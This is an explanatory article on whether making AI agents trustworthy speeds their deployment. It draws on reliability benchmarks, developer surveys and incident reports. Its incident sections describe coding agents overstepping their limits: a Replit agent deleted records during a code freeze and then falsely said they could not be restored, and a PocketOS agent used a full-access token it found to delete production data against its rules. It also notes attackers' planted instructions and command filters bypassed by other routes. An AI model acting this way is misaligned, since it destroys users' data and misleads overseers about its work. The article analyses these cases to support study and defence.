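# Deployment of unreliable AI agents despite publicized failures

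## The argument that safer agents spread faster, and the reply to it

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions toward a goal, with little or no human input between them. From 2025 on, companies and individuals adopted agents that write code, browse the web and run everyday tasks, while the press reported those agents' failures. In April 2026, a coding agent running on a model from Anthropic took nine seconds to delete the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses (Farrant, 2026, *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*). Between the end of that month and June, annualized revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, rose from over $10 billion to over $14 billion, according to the Chinese business publication 虎嗅网 (2026, *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？*).

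Some writers argue that AI safety research removes an obstacle to the use of agents by making them trustworthy, and so speeds both their deployment and the race toward more autonomous systems. Others answer that agents are spreading whether or not anyone makes them trustworthy, so the research does little to speed this up. But the fact that people deployed flawed agents doesn't settle whether they would have deployed better ones faster or more widely.

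### How agents act, and who trusts them

A language model on its own produces only text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that treats some of that text as requests to open a file, run a command, or fetch a web page. The program carries out each request and adds the result to what the model reads next. The model then produces another request, and the loop continues until the task is complete or a person stops it. An agent's mistake has often taken effect before anyone sees it, and later steps build on it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer usually does no harm until somebody acts on it.

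How much damage a wrong step can do depends on what the agent can access. Software companies usually keep a test copy of their product, called the staging environment, separate from the production system, which is the live software and data that customers depend on. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* explains that a production system has to stay online as much as possible, because otherwise customers lose access and the company loses money. A mistake in staging may take an afternoon to fix. But the separation protects customers only if the agent's access is limited to staging. The PocketOS agent was working in staging when it deleted the production data, as Aquino (2026) recounts in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*.

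A permission prompt adds another barrier. Before the agent carries out an action, the surrounding program shows the user what the agent is about to do and asks for approval. Unlike a written rule such as "never delete data", which the model reads along with its other input and may fail to follow, the prompt blocks the action until the user approves it, though it helps only if the user reads it.

Reliability here means how consistently an agent does what it should under ordinary conditions, and how limited the damage is when it fails. An agent that fails once in a thousand tasks but can erase a company's records when it does may be less reliable than one that fails ten times as often but can only spoil a draft. Trustworthiness is a stricter standard, which requires that people can in fact rely on the agent, including when an attacker has planted instructions in a web page it reads. An agent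 is trusted if people believe they can rely on it.

Trust in AI agents doesn't always track their reliability. Aquino describes a study from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in which people with an AI system at hand tended to accept its output with little scrutiny and more confidence, even when the output was wrong. Trust can also fall with no sign that the agents have got worse. In July 2026, the technology outlet VentureBeat surveyed organizations that deploy autonomous agents and found that 75 percent either let agents make certain production changes with only automated checks or were preparing to do so within a year. In August the figure was 56 percent, as Plumb (2026) reported in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. The agents themselves probably didn't change that much in a month. Respondents may have grown more cautious, or a different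 mix of companies may have answered.

Buyers act on how trustworthy they believe an agent is, which can differ from how trustworthy it actually is. A more reliable agent therefore attracts more users only if they, or someone they listen to, notice the improvement.

### The acceleration argument

Set out step by step, the argument that trustworthy agents spread faster runs as follows.

1. Companies and users hold back from an AI system that fails too often or too badly to be worth having, or that they fear might harm them.
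2. Work on trustworthiness makes those failures rarer or cheaper, and so takes away a reason for holding back.
3. Wider deployment brings developers money and better tools, with which they build more capable and more autonomous systems sooner.
4. The people who decide on deployment bear only part of the harm if it goes wrong, so they accept more risk than is good for everyone else.
5. Work on trustworthiness can therefore bring forward the release of systems that are still too dangerous, even though it makes each system safer than it would otherwise have been.

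In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the researcher Michael Nielsen (2023) defended the commercial part of this chain by calling practical alignment work, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend, "extremely accelerationist". Nielsen compared it to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb goes off. Without that mechanism, bombs would explode at random, nobody would build them, and there would be no nuclear threat. Similarly, a chatbot that insulted its users would have attracted few customers and little investment. The essay presents a dilemma and does not conclude that researchers should stop. Practical alignment work may hasten the arrival of unsafe systems, but it may also be the only way to learn how to build safe ones.

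Two years later, *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) made the argument more fully. It said that alignment research makes the commercial development of superintelligence "far more tractable". Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms people at virtually any cognitive task. One example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. Its effect on the pace of AI is still in dispute. Nielsen sees the deepest danger in the power that superintelligence would give its users, for instance to design a weapon. Controlling the systems does not remove that danger, so research that improves control but also brings that power sooner may do more harm than good.

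Both essays are about alignment in general and systems far more advanced than a coding assistant. The argument is narrower when applied to today's agents, but in one respect more plausible, because customers would pay for an agent that leaves the database alone. There is also some evidence that deployment leads to faster development. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, although that figure covers all of the company's products. Developers also use agents in their own work. 虎嗅网 reported that by May 2026 Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models could complete more than 80 percent of the company's internal code.

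An example with invented numbers shows when the argument applies. Suppose that a company will deploy an agent once the yearly chance of a serious accident falls below 5 percent. The public, which would suffer most of the damage, would be better off if the company waited until the chance fell below 1 percent. The chance is now 8 percent. If research lowers it to 3 percent, the company will deploy the agent and the public will be worse off, but if research lowers it to half a percent, the deployment will be worth having. If the chance had started at 4 percent, the company would have deployed the agent anyway, and the same research would only have reduced the harm. People who give the reply are in effect claiming that companies would have deployed the agents of 2025 and 2026 even without the safety research.

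Much also depends on how AI systems fail as they grow more capable. If failures grow gradually, each improvement in safety prevents some harm, and people get warnings along the way. If a system can behave well for years and its more capable successor can then fail suddenly and on a large scale, fixing the small failures may remove the warnings without preventing the large one. Some people also dispute that speed is bad, because a delay lets computing hardware accumulate, so that a later breakthrough would produce a larger and more abrupt jump in AI capabilities. Someone who holds that view can accept every step of the argument about deployment and still reject the conclusion that the research does harm.

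The claim that safer agents spread faster also has an optimistic version. Its supporters say that policymakers and investors wrongly assume safety slows a company down while less careful rivals pull ahead. They argue that models that dependably do what people want are better products, so alignment is a competitive advantage and deserves investment for that reason alone. They compare it to solar power, which was long an expensive choice for idealists but became cheap after decades of research and public support. They grant that the techniques that are commercially useful today may not be enough to control much more capable systems. Supporters of this version and those who worry about acceleration agree that reliability speeds adoption, but disagree about whether faster adoption is a benefit or a danger. If reliability turned out to make little difference to adoption, both arguments would lose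 a premise.

### The reply

The reply takes aim at that shared premise. It has four parts.

1. The agents that companies offered from 2025 on were unreliable.
2. This was publicly known.
3. People and companies deployed them widely all the same.
4. So making agents trustworthy would add little to their deployment.

Incident reports, news coverage and usage figures can confirm or refute the claims that agents are unreliable, that their failures are publicized and that they are widely used. The PocketOS case shows how quickly a failure could become public. The entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), is dated three days after the deletion. Such reports continued in September, when *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

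*Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) gives that figure for business spending on AI coding tools in 2026. OpenAI's agents for coding and office work had about 20 million weekly users by August, 虎嗅网 reported. In a survey by IBM, which helps companies adopt agents, 55 percent of organizations were developing or deploying a way of working built around them, according to Aquino. Adoption was large by all three measures, although spending on coding tools includes simpler assistants that only suggest the next line, and a company still "developing" its approach may not have given an agent access to anything important. After losing the database, PocketOS founder Jer Crane complained that the industry connects agents to production systems faster than it builds the means to make that safe, according to Farrant.

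The claim that better agents would have spread only a little faster is an inference, because nobody has observed what would have happened with better agents. It is a claim about how much more deployment follows from a given gain in reliability, all else equal. Companies differ in how much risk they will accept, and those already using agents are the ones that can tolerate today's failures. The effect of greater reliability depends partly on how many other companies would start using agents if failures became somewhat rarer, and partly on what current users would do with a better agent, and a count of current users measures neither. A company might keep the same number of agents but stop reviewing their work, or use them in production for the first time.

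People who say that reliability work adds "little" deployment can mean quite different things. The strongest version is that reliability has no effect, because buyers want what agents can do and put up with the failures. On this view, the same customers would adopt a more reliable agent at the same time and give it the same freedom. One well-documented case of a company holding back an agent because it was unreliable, then releasing it once it improved, would refute this.

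A more modest version of the claim is that reliability affects deployment, but much less than capability, price and competition do. A company that fears its rivals will ship software twice as fast may adopt an agent it does not much trust, and a large drop in price may bring in more users than a large drop in errors. Isolated cases of caution do not count against this version, because it concerns the relative size of these effects. Testing it would require estimating how much each factor affects deployment, which is difficult because new models tend to improve in capability and reliability at the same time.

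Someone can also grant that reliability speeds deployment a good deal and still defend the reply by arguing that companies would supply the reliability anyway. Customers complain about deleted files and pay for agents that delete fewer of them, so developers already have reason to fix the problem, and an extra safety researcher speeds up the fix very little. Nielsen's description of alignment as "market-supplied safety" fits this argument well, although the essay uses the phrase to argue that people worried about AI should work on the kinds of safety that markets neglect. If the argument is right, agents may well still spread faster as they improve, but an outside researcher deserves less of the blame for that and less of the credit for making agents safer. The argument is weaker for theoretical research. A company keeps much of the benefit when it repairs a fault in its own product, but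 far less when it funds theoretical work that any competitor could use, so it has less reason to pay for that work.

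## What makes an agent unreliable, and how use grew as trust fell

The reply starts from the claim that the agents of 2025 and 2026 were unreliable. News reports can't establish this on their own, since they leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong. Researchers at Princeton University tested it by giving agents the same tasks repeatedly. Their paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), takes its approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields in which engineers break reliability down into several properties instead of relying on an average success rate.

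### Four dimensions of reliability

The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that test a general assistant on browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent talks to customers, changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

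Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Each agent attempted each task five times. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded, the task's score is (2*p* − 1)², and the researchers averaged this over all tasks. Five successes and five failures both score 1, because both are consistent. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The researchers also compared each agent's actions, time and spending across attempts.

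Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. The researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of dates and the names of data fields, and made tools fail at random 20 percent of the time. They then divided the success rate under the new conditions by the original rate, so a fall from 80 to 60 percent gives a score of 0.75.

Predictability measures how well an agent's confidence predicts its results. After each task, the agent estimated the probability that it had succeeded. The researchers squared the difference between this estimate and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), averaged the squares, and subtracted the average from 1. An agent that is 90 percent sure loses 0.01 on that task if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. An agent can estimate its overall success rate well and still be unable to tell which tasks it got wrong, so its confidence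 wouldn't help a user decide which results to check.

Safety here covers only how often an agent breaks a rule, for instance by refunding the wrong amount, and how bad the consequences are. The score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, as judged by another language model. An agent that causes the most serious kind of harm in 2 percent of its tasks would still score 0.98. Because a high average can hide rare disasters, the researchers left safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions.

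Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose much faster than reliability across models released over 24 months. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Recent models were better at estimating their chances of success and broke fewer rules. But agents that could solve a task often did not solve it every time, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Many models also did worse when the researchers rephrased an instruction, although most still performed well when tools failed. The researchers ran only one agent program on each benchmark, and other programs might have produced different results.

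### Measurements from the second half of 2026

No later study has repeated the Princeton tests on newer models, so nobody has measured directly whether the gap between accuracy and reliability has narrowed. Studies with other tasks suggest that the gap has narrowed for the best models on well-structured work, but that agents remain erratic on more open-ended work.

The most favorable results come from *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a set of 467 tasks in which agents make long series of requests to other software, with each request depending on earlier ones. Every model attempted each task five times. For the leading models, the share of tasks solved on all five attempts was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below the average success rate. For GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, the gap was 26.3 points. Even the weakest models solved about 85 percent of the tasks at least once, so the ranking depended mostly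 on consistency.

In *OpenGameEval* (2026), agents programmed and explored inside a game engine. The share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in five attempts was about 31 points higher than the share it solved every time. Using the average attempt instead of the best of five would give a smaller gap, but even by the harsher measure, the gap for the best model in *APIFlow-Bench* would have been only about 6 points. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks. Agents did about equally well each time on most of them, but results varied between runs on 18 percent for one OpenAI model and 46 percent for Anthropic's Sonnet.

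Agents also did much worse in less orderly surroundings. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) added hazards to the agents' environment, and the success rate of the five best models fell from 92.9 to 46.3 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93 percent of the original tasks on a single attempt, but only 44 percent of the tasks with hazards, even when the best of four attempts counted. Most of the loss therefore came from tasks that agents could no longer do at all, rather than from bad luck on one attempt. Rabanser and colleagues had warned that their own robustness tests covered only some of the changes that agents meet in practice.

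In November, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 100 programming tasks written by experienced engineers. Each model attempted each task five times. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit on all five attempts. The researchers had picked the tasks because they were hard for current models, so this result reflects limited ability as well as inconsistency, and is weak evidence of how often agents fail at routine work.

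### How small errors add up

An agent can get almost every step right and still fail at most long tasks. Suppose that a task takes 100 steps, that each has a 99 percent chance of going right, and that a single mistake ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent, so that a mistake at one makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely, the chance of finishing successfully is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

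If an agent has a 99 percent chance of getting each step right, it fails nearly two times out of three on a 100-step task. If the chance is 99.9 percent, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time. A user would barely notice this improvement on any one step, but it can determine whether a long task is worth giving to an agent, so a company might start using agents for such tasks quite suddenly.

Real agents don't fit this formula well. On the programming tasks of Vrdoljak and colleagues, the median number of steps per attempt ranged from 33 to 166 across models and had little relation to their scores. If each step had a 99 percent chance of success, the formula would predict success rates of 72 percent for 33 steps and 19 percent for 166. One reason for the mismatch is that many steps are checks. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and fix the fault. If the agent in the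 example noticed and repaired nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in a thousand would leave an unrepaired mistake, and its chance of success would rise from 37 to 90 percent.

Mistakes also tend to come in clusters, because an agent that misunderstands the task at the start will take many wrong steps. At an error rate of 1 percent per step, an agent makes an average of one mistake per 100-step task. If each failed attempt contains ten mistakes, only one attempt in ten fails. If mistakes were independent, the same number would be spread over far more attempts.

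An agent can recover from a mistake only if the damage can be undone. It can try again after breaking a test copy of a program, but not after sending a payment or erasing the only copy of a file. *APIFlow-Bench* notes that an agent whose requests have outside effects "does not get free retries". For such work, the chance of success on the first attempt matters more than the chance of eventual success.

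### Errors, attacks and wrong aims

All these tests measure ordinary error, in which an agent tries to do what the user asked and gets it wrong. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left out attacks. An attacker looks for an input that causes mistakes and then uses it repeatedly. An agent that mishandles one web page in ten thousand may seem very reliable until somebody works out what caused the error and builds a thousand more pages like it.

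An agent could also have wrong aims, meaning that it pursues something its user doesn't want. Even a reliable agent can have this problem, since it can pursue the wrong goal consistently and skillfully. Most of the publicized failures of 2025 and 2026 were ordinary errors or successful attacks. Customers who pay for agents that delete fewer files are less likely to pay for protection against wrong aims, which they haven't yet seen in an agent. The rapid or slow spread of error-prone agents is therefore poor evidence about the effect of research into wrong aims, although the argument about acceleration often covers both problems.

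### What developers report about use and trust

The best-known evidence that people use AI they don't trust comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that surveys developers every year. The 2025 survey ran from May 29 to June 23 and received 49,009 responses from 166 countries, according to ADTmag (2026). It found that 84 percent of respondents used or planned to use AI tools in their development work, up from 76 percent a year earlier. Of the respondents, 33 percent trusted the accuracy of the tools' output and 46 percent distrusted it. Tech Brew (2025) reported that distrust was 31 percent in 2024. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) presented growing use and falling trust as the survey's main result.

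The share of developers already using AI tools, not counting those who only planned to, rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). A 2025 survey of people who program in Solidity, a language for blockchain applications, found a similar mix of use and doubt, with 88 percent using AI tools at least monthly and 45 percent distrusting the output.

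But "AI tools" includes chatbots and programs that complete a line of code, and most developers did not use agents in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*, only 14 percent of developers in the 2025 survey used agents daily, 38 percent had no plans to start, and 87 percent were concerned about agents' accuracy. This combination of fairly low use and widespread doubt fits the view that unreliability holds adoption back at least as well as it fits the reply.

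A smaller survey in late April 2026, with 1,100 respondents, asked about agents again. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) compares the answers with those of the year before (in percent):

| Use of AI agents at work | 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 14 | 37 |
| Weekly | 9 | 13 |
| Monthly or less often | 8 | 9 |
| No, but plan to | 17 | 4 |
| No, only other AI tools | 37 | 16 |
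| No AI tools at all | 14 | 21 |

Total use of agents nearly doubled, from 31 to 59 percent, while worry about them declined. The share of respondents who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using agents fell from 57 to 47 percent, and for security the share fell from 56 to 44 percent. Developers thus took up agents as their confidence grew, as one would expect if better agents attract more users. People may also have worried less once they were used to agents. Cost became less of an obstacle too, and the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people. The share who use no AI at all rose from 14 to 21 percent, which suggests such a difference, unless some developers had turned against the technology.

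The full 2026 survey drew 30,903 responses. In *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), Stack Overflow asked how far respondents trust output from "AI tools or AI agents" in their work. Of the 14,304 people who answered this question, 48 percent trusted the output when they could easily check it, 16 percent trusted it for many tasks but not for important decisions, and 16 percent trusted it only for low-risk tasks. Twelve percent did not trust it for most tasks, and fewer than 7 percent trusted it for many tasks including important decisions.

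Stack Overflow combines all the answers that express at least some trust in AI and reports a rise from 31 percent in 2025 to 87 percent in 2026. The two figures aren't comparable because the new answers let people say under what conditions they trust AI. A developer who distrusted its accuracy in 2025 could have chosen "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing their mind. The 2026 survey also doesn't separate trust in agents from trust in AI generally. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow also changed its question about AI use, and that respondents choose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's own channels. They may not be typical of developers as a whole.

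Developers had adopted agents widely by 2026, but mostly for work they could check before it did any harm. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 66 percent of AI users work with coding agents, and 67 percent of those developing with AI use it to write code in areas they know well. Only 20 percent use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot production systems. In the April survey, 63 percent rarely or never let agents run without supervision.

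Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, still considers trust important despite the surveys. In McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, he said that adoption had moved faster than confidence and that this gap "is shaping how quickly AI can scale". Stack Overflow has an interest in that conclusion because it sells companies a product meant to make AI more trustworthy.

### Why people use what they distrust

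Using a tool without trusting it makes sense if checking its work takes much less time than doing the work. Suppose a programmer needs an hour to write a piece of code and ten minutes to check an agent's version, and writes the code from scratch whenever the agent is wrong. If the agent is right 70 percent of the time, the task takes 28 minutes on average. The agent saves time on average as long as it is right more than one time in six. Raising its accuracy from 70 to 90 percent would cut the average to 16 minutes, but the programmer already had good reason to use it at 70 percent.

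Rabanser and colleagues similarly say that coding assistants became widespread despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews the output before it takes effect. In their view, an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. Reliability could therefore have little effect on the deployment of supervised agents but a large effect on that of unsupervised ones.

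The gains can also be large enough to outweigh considerable doubt. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that few people in the comparison group would already be using AI. Tools that complete code as the developer types raised commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent.

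Far less of this reached users. Developers worked on 50 percent more projects but released only 30 percent more software. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the release figure excludes autonomous agents, which can't release software directly. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not. Demirer and colleagues think that the work people still do, such as reviewing and testing, limits output. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so a large increase in one makes up for only a little of the other. They also suggest that AI could ease this limit by producing better code that needs less review. If so, more reliable agents would raise output even among developers who already use them.

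Developers may also have little choice about using AI. Shopify told employees that it expected them to use AI effectively, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites both companies and examines a third, unnamed one. In June 2025, that company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before accepting. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

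The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month to remove the effect of company-wide changes, and their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. Two other statistical methods gave smaller and less certain effects. The announcement changed output very little. The gain began when a developer started using AI and grew with experience, so the order seems to have mattered mainly because it got people to start. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the gain came from better models, because the company's records don't show which model a developer used and each new release coincided with rising use. The company also paid for unlimited AI use, so its results are closer to an upper bound than to an average.

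As output grew, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with written comments from human reviewers fell from 39 to 21 percent. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, although He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and outages. Careful review may explain why a company starts using agents it doesn't fully trust, but at this company reviewers had less time for it because of the agents' output.

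## Coding agents that destroyed data, and what followed

In the two best-known deletions by coding agents, the agents could change live data without approval, so nobody could check their work before it took effect. Both victims had written instructions in place that should have prevented the damage, and both kept using agents afterwards.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Replit lets people build an app by describing it to an AI agent, and hosts the finished app and its database. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, tried to build "a commercial grade app" with it, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Vibe coding means telling an agent what the software should do and letting it write the code. Lemkin spent about 100 hours on the project and posted about his progress on X. The Stack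 reported that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

The app had a database of business executives and their companies. The agent could change the live records because Replit used one database for both development and the live app. SaaStr admitted in its account of the incident that Lemkin's team had never imagined this.

By the ninth day, Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze". According to Tom's Hardware, the instruction was "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text given to the model, because Replit had no setting to enforce it. Replit also had no mode in which Lemkin could discuss plans with the agent without letting it act.

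During the freeze, the agent queried the database, got empty results, and ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. It then wrote that Lemkin could not roll the database back to an earlier version. Fortune reported that this was false and that Lemkin recovered the data manually. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes Fast Company, which credits Replit with the recovery. The agent probably gave the false answer partly because it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the answer instead of relying on it.

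Much of the story comes from Lemkin's own posts. The Stack noted that he had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and considered "production" an overstatement for a quickly built pet project. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Nine months later, an agent using a newer model deleted PocketOS data that other businesses needed every day. The agent, built into the code editor Cursor, used Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Crane, posted on X the next day.

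On April 24, 2026, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that its login details did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's software. This required an API token, a string of characters that works as a key to another company's service. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task and used it to send Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the production database.

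The token the agent found gave it access to everything in the account. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete data. He complained that Railway offers no way to limit what a token can do. Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that more limited tokens did exist, but that the process for creating one didn't make it obvious which to choose.

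Crane also wrote that the agent broke both Cursor's standard safety rules and those PocketOS had added. When he asked the agent why, it quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requests them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover deleting a volume, though its purpose was clear. The agent added that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Many news outlets called this answer a confession. But Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation. The answer is therefore weak evidence of what led to the deletion.

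The agent's wrong guess caused an outage because of how Railway handled deletions and backups. A customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately, without confirmation. According to Crane, Railway also kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted too. The latest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

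On Sunday, Railway restored the data from offsite backups that it keeps in case of disasters. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that this took half an hour once Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, were in touch. Abdelwahab wrote that PocketOS got all its data back. The harm was therefore about two days of disruption and emergency work, rather than the permanent loss that Crane's first post seemed to describe.

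Many people on X blamed PocketOS for trusting an agent with critical work, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Crane blamed Cursor and, even more, Railway. He stressed that PocketOS had used the best model on sale, so nobody could say it should have used a better one. A more limited token, a confirmation step or a delay on deletion would have greatly reduced the damage from the same wrong guess. Safeguards like these make an agent more reliable without changing the model.

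### Later deletions

Reports of similar accidents continued, but the evidence for them is thinner. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July 2026 Reddit post in which a developer said that Claude Opus 5 had emptied the live database of a personal website. The agent had given a tool the address of the live database instead of a scratch copy that could be wiped. The developer could restore most of the data. No one else has confirmed the story.

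The report that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in September also rests on one person's account, a Reddit post its author later deleted, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause in its title. A junction is a link that makes a folder stored elsewhere appear inside another folder, so a program that empties the outer folder may also delete the linked folder's contents.

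In October, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from a production company's server. The claim came from unnamed sources (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). The broadcaster, TV4, denied it (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup, and moved the premiere to 2027 (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*). Unless better evidence appears, this case should not count as an agent's failure.

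In the November case, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages and lost a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. Baude told the story himself as a warning to others, and recovered the files through Dropbox.

### What caused the damage in 290 reports

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) gathered 290 public reports of coding agents misusing the files on people's computers, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were fault reports on GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security vulnerabilities. The researchers removed duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

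Of the 290 reports, only 158 describe incidents with confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate how an attacker could cause harm, and 83 describe a weakness with no demonstrated effect. The researchers worked out their categories by hand on 100 reports, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed the results.

A report could have several causes, so the numbers in this table overlap:

| Cause | Reports |
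|---|---|
| **The model** | **168** |
| Took an action the user did not want | 130 |
| Did not follow the user's instructions | 56 |
| Followed an attacker's instructions | 21 |
| **The program around the model** | **218** |
| Its protections failed | 147 |
| Its fixed rules did not suit the task | 130 |
| **The user's review** | **105** |
| Actions went through with automatic approval | 80 |
| The permission prompt was uninformative | 31 |

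The surrounding program played a part in 75 percent of the reports and the model in 58 percent. Many protections cover only one way of doing something. A program may stop the agent from opening a certain file with its built-in reading tool but still let it display the file by typing a command. Some programs also filter commands, but they check the wording rather than the effect, so blocking the usual command for deleting files does not block a line of Python that deletes them.

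More capable models would not solve all of this. In 28 of the reports, the program had shortened the record of a long session and the user's instruction was no longer in the text the model read, so even a model that always obeyed could not have followed it.

Failed user review was a factor in 105 reports, or 36 percent. In most of these, nobody looked at the action, often because the user had turned on bypass mode, which lets the agent act without asking for approval. In others, the user saw a prompt but couldn't tell from it what the command would do. The 36 percent figure is not the rate at which review fails, because people rarely report a bad command that they read and stopped.

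Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks for which Zhong and colleagues knew whether recovery was possible, 40 percent caused at least some permanent loss, 29 percent took considerable effort to repair, and 31 percent were easy to repair. Lemkin, Crane and Baude all got their data back, so these famous cases may understate the harm to people who have no backups and can't reach a chief executive for help. In 68 percent of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on without appearing to notice anything wrong.

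Zhong and colleagues then built YoloFS, a file system that lets an agent undo its own mistakes and holds back its changes until the user approves them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes before they took effect. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before while interrupting the user less. If products adopt a design like this, people will have less reason to supervise agents closely and may give them more to do. The safety gain would then also increase deployment, consistent with the acceleration argument.

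### Repairs, and what the victims did next

Within 72 hours of the Replit incident, Masad announced changes that addressed most of its causes. New apps would get separate databases for development and live use, and by default the agent would have access only to the development database. Replit also improved its tools for restoring earlier versions, gave the agent access to the documentation on backups, and began work on a planning mode in which the agent would make no changes. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted that Replit could yet enforce a real freeze.

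After the deletion, Lemkin wrote "I will never trust Replit again", as Analytics India Magazine reported. About a week later he was still using the product and praising its "mega improvements", according to SFist (2025). By late 2025 he had built more than ten live apps with Replit, and people had used them over 750,000 times, as he wrote for SaaStr (2025). In May 2026, according to SaaStr (2026), the business had three human workers and more than 20 agents, including one built on Replit that sent marketing campaigns on its own.

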